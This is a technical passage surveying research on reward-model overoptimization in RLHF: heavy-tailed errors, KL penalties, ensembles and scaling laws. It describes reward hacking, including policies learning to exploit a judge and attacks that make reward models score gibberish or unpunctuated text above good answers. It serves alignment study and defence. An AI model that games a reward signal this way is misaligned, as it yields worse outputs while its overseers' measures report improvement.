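Independence would mean that a reward model overrates excellent and terrible responses equally often and by equal amounts, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this. Some dependence is harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the true reward and the error be jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Among responses scoring above a high threshold $m$, the average true reward is then about

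$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m.$$

The numerator is the covariance between score and true reward on the reference model's responses. If it is positive, as it always is when $a > b$, stronger optimization keeps helping.

Other kinds of dependence do harm even with light tails. For example, suppose the true reward is standard normal and the reward model is exactly right except on poor responses, with a true reward between −2 and −1, where its error is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The score is unbiased at every level of true reward, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.80. Suppose a policy keeps only the reference model's responses that score above a threshold.

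| Poor responses with an error | Threshold | KL (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| All | 5 | 9.2 | −1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 17.8 | −0.9 |

At a threshold of 1, most of the selected responses are good. But a response that deserves a score above 5 occurs about three times in ten million, while a poor response that scores above 5 occurs about once in ten thousand.

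The last row shows that a low average error guarantees little. Errors are so rare that the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is 0.02 points, and the correlation between score and true reward is above 0.999. No realistic test set would reveal a problem. Yet at about the same distance from the reference model as OpenAI's final 1.3-billion-parameter summarization policy, the selected responses are worse on average than the reference model's.

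Optimizing a score can lower the true reward when the score's error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. In a heavy-tailed example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors tend to occur where the true reward is near its minimum, and optimizing the score drives the true reward down to that minimum. The decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail weight alone does not determine the harm.

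### Searching real reward models for extreme scores

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and the Pythia model's scores for random token sequences were both close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier right tail than a normal distribution.

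A sample of 16,000 responses gives little information about events with a probability of one in a billion, so the team also searched for extreme scores directly. They ran a gradient-guided algorithm for 1,000 iterations, changing tokens in 133-token sequences to raise Starling's score. The best sequence had a log-probability of −1,340 under the Llama model, or about −10 per token, which is close to that of random tokens. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, and its mean reward would be less than 0.03 points higher. If the scores are normally distributed, a policy with the same KL divergence could raise its mean reward by nearly five standard deviations by favouring ordinary responses with high scores.

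These results are consistent with light tails but do not prove them. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards. They also suspect that gold reward falls in overoptimization experiments because error and quality are dependent, not because the error is heavy-tailed.

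Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) later obtained much higher scores in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They trained a language model to write text that becomes gibberish when a fixed random permutation replaces each token with another. The reward model scored only the permuted text. Their main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. On 100 test prompts, it gave the gibberish an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5. All 800 attack responses scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so unfamiliar text does not score well by default, and the attack had to find particular patterns.

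The attack used no KL penalty, so it does not show that a policy near its reference model would produce such text. In the closed-form optimum, a single response becomes common only if its score advantage divided by $\beta$ exceeds its negative log-probability under the reference model. At 10 nats per token, a gibberish response of 2,048 tokens has a log-probability of about −20,000. An advantage of 26 points would make that response common only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0013, although many such responses could together become common at a larger $\beta$. A KL penalty should therefore be good at preventing gibberish, but it offers less protection against reward errors on fluent text, which is far more likely under the reference model.

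Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found errors of both kinds. They trained an attacking policy to write responses that one reward model scored above the average for ordinary responses and a second model scored as low as possible. Four annotators then checked 50 pairs per method. The table shows how often they judged the higher-scoring response to be worse.

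| Target reward model | Synonym substitution | Ordinary over-optimized policy | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The 27-billion-parameter reward model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest overrated responses without punctuation. A language model can repeat a prompt or omit punctuation with a modest increase in KL. The errors are also not independent of quality, since the attacker found them on poor responses.

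Researchers can also find such failures without adversarial search. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good response and one that games the reward, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. All eight reward models it tested failed severely on some of these patterns.

### Stronger penalties and ensembles

One remedy is a penalty that reacts more strongly to large probability ratios. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$,

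$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

At $\alpha = 2$, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$. In the power-law example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.003 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 18.4. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in reward for a family of heavy tails that shrink like $e^{-t^\theta}$ with $\theta$ below 1. Power laws have heavier tails than these, and the theorem does not cover them.

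Common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiments created heavy tails by raising the proxy scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. The gold reward eventually collapsed with a KL penalty but levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because all the runs used $\beta = 1$ and the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises.

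Another remedy is to average several reward models, in the hope that their errors cancel. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, especially when their members differ from pretraining onward, but do not eliminate it, because some errors are common to all the members. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If $J$ reward models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

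$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Adding members to the ensemble cannot reduce the variance of its mean error below $\rho\sigma^2$. In one of their tests, averaging four reward models reduced the variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. For normal errors, this lowers the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ by only 18% compared with a single model. The true reduction may be larger, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks like an error that all the members share.

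Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a trainer needs some outside measure of quality. When they selected the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems, averaging five reward models instead of using one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the judgments of several evaluators first improved on similar problems, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

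Even when ensemble members do disagree, penalizing disagreement may not help in ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and gold reward on SFT responses, but a strong negative correlation (−0.70) on their attacker's responses. High disagreement is strong evidence of a bad response, but small differences are mostly noise.

### Training reward models on their own errors

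Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement to collect training data instead. They added about 1,000 comparisons to the reward model's training data, each with an ordinary response labeled as better than an attacker's, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. The best reward they reached in the synthetic tests was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that the stopping point mattered less.

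This method generates the responses missing from the old data and assumes they are bad, so unlike importance weighting, it does not need the old data to cover the new policy's responses. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested reward models with typing errors, gradient-guided token swaps, plausible word substitutions and inserted sentences. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against the others, while combining methods gave broader protection and reduced reward hacking in RLHF. Testing with fewer than their 512 rounds of edits could make models look more robust than they are.

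Two other methods leave the comparisons unchanged. *HARVE* finds directions in the reward model's internal activations that correspond to known kinds of hacking and removes them from the final layer, which computes the score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to exploit a frozen reward model and a second network to recognize the exploits from the reward model's activations. During RLHF, the second network lowers the reward of suspicious responses.

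All these repairs depend on first finding examples of the error. Bukharin and colleagues' attack finds only responses on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any that both overrate.

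## Measured reward against KL in the overoptimization experiments

Human raters can reveal errors that reward models share, but they are expensive. Plotting true reward against KL requires measuring many small differences, and each measurement takes a large number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the raters with a gold reward model, which can score any number of responses at every stage of training.

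### A test in which the SFT model wrote the data

The gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts from an SFT policy and labelled 100,000 pairs by always preferring the response with the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the SFT policy's average score was zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

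These conditions favour the analogy between the reference model and a logging policy. The preference comparisons came from the policy that the team later optimized, so the source policy and the reference model were the same. The labels contained no noise and no disagreement between raters. The gold reward still rose and then fell under both methods, while the proxy reward kept rising.

One reason is that an SFT model rarely writes the kind of response optimization selects. The 90,000 training pairs contain 180,000 responses, of which about 180 rank in the top thousandth for their prompts. Only one random pair in a million has two such responses, so the training data probably include no such pair. Yet best-of-1,000 sampling uses the proxy to choose among responses of this kind.

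More data helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. New comparisons evidently mattered more than extra training steps. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for human raters. It comes from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to people because the reward models may be correlated. If the gold model and a proxy wrongly reward the same feature, the experiment counts that feature as quality.

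### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues express gold reward as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the KL divergence runs from the optimized policy to the initial one. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Here $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient and has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero locates the peaks:

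$$d^*_{\mathrm{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad R^*_{\mathrm{bon}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}; \qquad d^*_{\mathrm{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad R^*_{\mathrm{RL}} = \beta\, d^*_{\mathrm{RL}}.$$

For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL of 6.25 nats, with a gold reward of 1.25. The best-of-n curve always returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak, here 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the KL of its peak.

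The evidence for the best-of-n curve is stronger than for the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then ran an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, which the curve predicted well. They picked the reinforcement learning curve after trying several others, and it cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks in gold reward. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew. No single KL is therefore safe for all reward models. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller policy because it started from a higher gold score, but its gold reward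 peaked at almost the same KL.

Not every imperfect proxy produces a curve that rises and falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same constant. Such a proxy still ranks responses correctly, so selecting by it never does systematic harm.

### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n suits these experiments because its KL follows from $n$ alone, whereas the KL of a trained policy is an estimate from samples, with errors of its own. Suppose that no two responses to a prompt have the same score and that each is very improbable. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given one. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws falls below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$, and

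$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last integral equals $-1/n$. The formula gives 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 nats at $n = 60{,}000$. Reaching the 18 nats of OpenAI's final 1.3-billion-parameter summarization policy would take about 180 million draws per prompt.

The formula for the KL of best-of-n is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always gives the better one, its KL is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. They also proved that the formula overstates the KL by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$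 if no response has a probability above $\delta$. With $\delta = 10^{-12}$ and $n = 60{,}000$, the excess is below 0.01 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long responses but can be badly wrong for questions with one-word answers.

Mroueh derived similar limits for other divergences. His limit on the chi-squared divergence implies a coverage coefficient of at most $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$, which is 500 at $n = 1{,}000$. Any policy with a KL of 5.9 nats must have a coefficient of at least $e^{5.9}$, about 370, so the coefficient for best-of-n is close to the minimum possible at its KL. A trained policy at the same KL has no such upper limit on its coefficient, as the example of the one-in-a-billion response showed.

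### Reinforcement learning spends more KL

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a higher KL. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 article on the mathematics of these experiments, reports that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before the true objective declined.

The RLHF objective does not explain the difference, because no policy with the same KL, including best-of-n, has a higher proxy reward than the objective's exact optimum. If scores are normally distributed, then at 5.9 nats the optimum raises the mean score by 3.44 standard deviations and best-of-1,000 by 3.24. PPO without a KL penalty does not optimize this objective. Each step starts from the latest policy, and Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

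Some of that KL may come from changes that don't affect reward. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its responses with a certain phrase, and training leads the policy to open all of them that way. This change adds $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats of KL, as much as best-of-270 sampling, even if the phrase affects neither the proxy nor the gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

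The results for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. Reinforcement learning began with a somewhat larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A trainer therefore cannot use the KL at which best-of-n peaks as a limit for PPO.

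### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths, using a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy. A penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but at any given KL the gold reward was the same with or without it. Stopping an unpenalized run early would have had the same effect.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as expected from an objective that penalizes KL. The gold reward at that KL did not change, so the additional proxy reward was all error. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in its other runs. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from the rollout policy, which slows the growth of KL from the SFT model. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though the team did not know why. They cautioned that the penalty result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

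Later results are mixed. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. This is compatible with the KL penalty acting like early stopping, because any restraint on optimization improves a run that would otherwise go past its peak. To contradict Gao and colleagues, an experiment would have to show a higher gold reward at the same KL, or a benefit that early stopping cannot match.

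Ackermann and colleagues come closer to such a test in their work on gradient regularization, which penalizes the size of the training gradient instead of the distance from a reference model. They trained models on instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, tuned the strength of each penalty, and stopped every run early according to its training win rate. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. They also trained models on school mathematics problems, where the reward came from either another language model or an automatic check of the answer.

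| Task and Qwen 2.5 model | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B (win rate) | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B (win rate) | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 1.5B (accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, automatic check, 0.5B (accuracy) | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

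In the first three rows, the KL penalty helped even though the unpenalized runs had also stopped early, so it seems to have done more than end training sooner. However, the runs were not compared at equal KL, and training win rate may be an unreliable guide to the best stopping point. The last two rows suggest that the penalty is useful when the reward is easy to exploit. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the judge and fell far below the 37.5% it had scored before training. When an automatic check made the reward hard to exploit, the penalty was mostly a hindrance.

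The same group measured gold reward against KL on the Reddit summaries. Moving the anchor gave a higher gold reward at a given KL than any fixed-anchor penalty they tried. So the relation between gold reward and KL depends on how the policy is trained as well as the reward model, though the earlier experiment might suggest otherwise.

Even a penalty that works does not correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that maximizing an imperfect proxy within a smaller distance of the reference model is still maximizing the wrong objective. Its preferred approach is to lower the proxy's scores before optimization begins, to allow for possible error.

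### The gap between proxy and gold

The fitted curves also allow a check on the theory of reward error. For light-tailed errors, the average error can grow by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is $\sqrt2\,\sigma d$, a straight line in $d$. In the experiments the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$ as well. If its slope is $a$, the gap between proxy and gold reward is

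$$(a-\alpha)\,d + \beta d^2 \ \text{ for best-of-n}, \qquad (a-\alpha)\,d + \beta\, d\ln d \ \text{ for reinforcement learning}.$$

Both gaps grow faster than any straight line, so each must eventually cross the limit. Suppose $\sigma = 1$, $a - \alpha = 0.2$ and the best-of-n $\beta$ is 0.2, as before. At 10 nats the best-of-n gap is 2.6, well below the limit of 4.5. It crosses the limit at about 37 nats, which would take about $3\times10^{16}$ draws to reach. For reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.25$ and the same $a - \alpha$, the crossing is at about 16,500 nats.

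With coefficients like these, light-tailed errors could account for the curves across the measured range, but the curves would then have to bend at some larger KL. They cannot continue forever in any case, because a model with finitely many responses has bounded rewards. The straight line for the proxy is also only approximate, and Gao and colleagues found that it fitted poorly for best-of-n.

They suggest that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy could explain the linear part of the gap, because the gold reward would then gain a fixed share of what the proxy gains, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, and never fall. They expect the $\beta$ term to come mainly from responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the comparisons, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it where extra length no longer helps.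 They did not test this explanation separately.

Mroueh obtains a bound of similar shape, a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ minus a multiple of a KL divergence. But he assumes that the proxy's overestimation grows at least in proportion to the KL of the policy that is optimal for the true reward. The bound falls only because of that assumption, so it describes overoptimization more than it explains it.

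### Fresh comparisons and the same curves

If the gap comes from unfamiliar responses, new comparisons from the current policy should shrink it. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would predict. Suppose a trainer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, trains a new reward model before each, and the coefficients stay the same. Each round contributes $(d/k)\big(\alpha - \beta\ln(d/k)\big)$, so the total is

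$$d\,\big(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k\big).$$

Refreshing the data over $k$ rounds adds a total of $\beta d \ln k$, of which the second round contributes $0.69\,\beta d$ and the fourth only $0.29\,\beta d$. The calculation assumes that distances measured in $d$ add up, and it must fail for very short rounds, where the fitted curve is wrong.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, and for most methods the gains became small after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every design.

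Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the safest choice, because policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from that round's overoptimization. The diminishing gains agree with the logarithm in the formula, but the experiment did not test it directly because the total distance was not held fixed.

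### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also affects DPO and its relatives, even though these methods have no separate reward model and draw no new responses during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. They used seven penalty strengths and three losses: DPO, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, and SLiC, which stops widening the margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 judged how often the trained models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

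For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Under weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, then got worse as KL continued to grow. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly mattered, but their reward model was a separate network. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model.

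Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well when win rate replaced gold reward, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but do not determine its exact form.

Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss for not stopping probability from moving to responses outside the dataset, a weakness that Song and colleagues also pointed out. For example, suppose the data contain two contradictory labels for one pair, and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. The DPO loss is then equally low for a policy that gives each of them 50% and for one that gives almost all its probability to a third response. Training statistics also don't reveal the problem, since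 for DPO and SLiC the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate.

### How much KL a given amount of data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they argue, the best achievable gain in true reward is of order

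$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses admissible. The experimenter chooses the pairs to compare without knowing their rewards, and the reference policy also knows nothing about rewards. Then no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

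whether the labels are exact or follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The limit from $K$ is the sub-Gaussian inequality again. The limit from $M$ has a short proof of its own. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. All other responses have the same expected reward whatever the labels turn out to be, so a policy gains nothing on average by choosing them. At best it picks the highest reward $Z$, measured from the mean and counted as zero if negative, among the admissible responses that appear in the data. There are at most $2pM$ of these on average. For any positive $t$, Jensen's inequality gives

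$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $t$ gives the stated limit.

To show that a policy can come close, the proof takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair, which reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws a random group of about $e^K$ admissible responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked one, much as best-of-n does. With large budgets, its gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. The square root inside the logarithm at most halves the logarithm, so the two limits differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$.

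With $p = 0.1$ and $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, $\ln(1+2pM)$ is 11.0, and the gain cannot exceed $4.7\,\sigma$. Increasing the KL budget beyond 11 nats would not raise this limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would increase the usable KL budget by only 2.3 nats.

Under the theorem, raising the budget further never lowers true reward, though the gain levels off. This is because the theorem's proxy is the average true reward given the data, which is right on average for any policy chosen using that data. Real proxies have additional errors, and those must cause the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured.

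### Testing the 2026 law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Another 4-billion-parameter model served as the reference and wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For testing, the reference model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The team either selected the best of up to 8,192 responses, a KL divergence of up to 8.0 nats, or reweighted the responses using the formula for the KL-regularized optimum. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimization.

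They then fitted $a + b f(M)$ to ten proxies per setting, with four choices of $f$. For some of the settings, the table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation each fit explains.

| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 4B, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |
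| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The predicted form had an $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99 in every setting with exact labels, and around 0.95 to 0.96 with Bradley–Terry noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. They barely distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$, which fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest.

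The near-tie is expected over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\ln M$ rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and $\sqrt{\ln M}$ is almost linear in $\ln M$. If the two curves agree at both ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. They would be easier to tell apart at 30 million comparisons, where the gain beyond 300,000 comparisons would be 59% of the rise measured so far under $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and 74% under $\ln M$.

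The experiment also varied the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may have come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. The test prompts were new, so every gain depended on the proxy generalizing to responses that no comparison had included. The theorem allows for such generalization only through $p$, by letting different prompts share responses. It predicted the form of the curve well, but a mechanism other than the one in its proof may have produced the curve.

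Nobody has yet tested the law with policy training or human labels. Both methods in the experiment only choose among responses that the reference model wrote. PPO changes the model itself and uses KL so differently from best-of-n that a limit of $\ln M$ nats may be wrong for it. The fits cover only how the peak reward depends on $M$, not whether the KL at the peak grows with $\ln M$.

### Logarithmic returns and the bounds for logged data

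The bounds for recommender logs improve much faster with data. Their main error terms shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the records halves the uncertainty. Increasing the comparisons from one million to four million raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 5%.

The two rates describe different quantities. A bound for logged data limits the error in estimating a policy's reward, or the shortfall from a fixed target, whereas the 2026 law describes how much reward is available when the target moves further out as the data grow. More comparisons let a trainer identify rarer and better responses, but with normally distributed rewards, a response ten times rarer is only slightly better.

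The coverage bounds for offline preference training give nearly the same KL budget, because they become uninformative when the target is more than about $\ln n$ nats from the reference model. At a fixed distance, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but the distance at which the bounds stay informative grows only as $\ln n$.

For a fixed amount of slack, the KL that London and Sandler's theorem permits grows almost in proportion to the number of records. Doubling the log therefore nearly doubles the permitted KL, whereas doubling the comparisons in the 2026 law adds 0.7 nats to the budget. But the theorem's KL is between distributions over decision rules, not over responses. A trainer who set a language model's KL budget in proportion to the number of comparisons would be using a rate derived for a different divergence.

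## Estimating the KL penalty from sampled tokens

The two divergences also differ in how easy they are to compute. London and Sandler's penalty is based on the squared distance between the old and new weights, so an engineer can compute it exactly from a simple formula, without sampling.

There is no such formula for two language models. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the KL divergence is a sum over every possible string. In the earlier example of 200-token responses, that means about $10^{940}$ terms. Because a model writes one token at a time, the sum splits into smaller ones:

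$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to position $t$. Each divergence inside the brackets compares two distributions over the next token, which software can compute exactly. The outer average covers every way a response might begin, and trainers can only estimate it from the few responses they sample for each prompt.

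### Three estimators

In a blog post, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways to estimate the divergence from a sample $y$. With $q = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

$$k_1 = -\ln q, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\ln q)^2, \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \ln q.$$

The first, $k_1$, is the log ratio from the definition of KL. Its average over the policy's samples is correct, but single values are often negative, even though a KL divergence never is. The second, $k_2$, squares the log ratio, which removes the negative values but biases the average. The third, $k_3$, adds $q-1$ to $k_1$. This does not change the average, because $q$ averages 1 under the policy, and it keeps $k_3$ from being negative, because $\ln q$ never exceeds $q-1$.

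Suppose a policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 = 0.368$ nats.

| Estimator | If the policy samples the common token | If it samples the rare token | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.435 |
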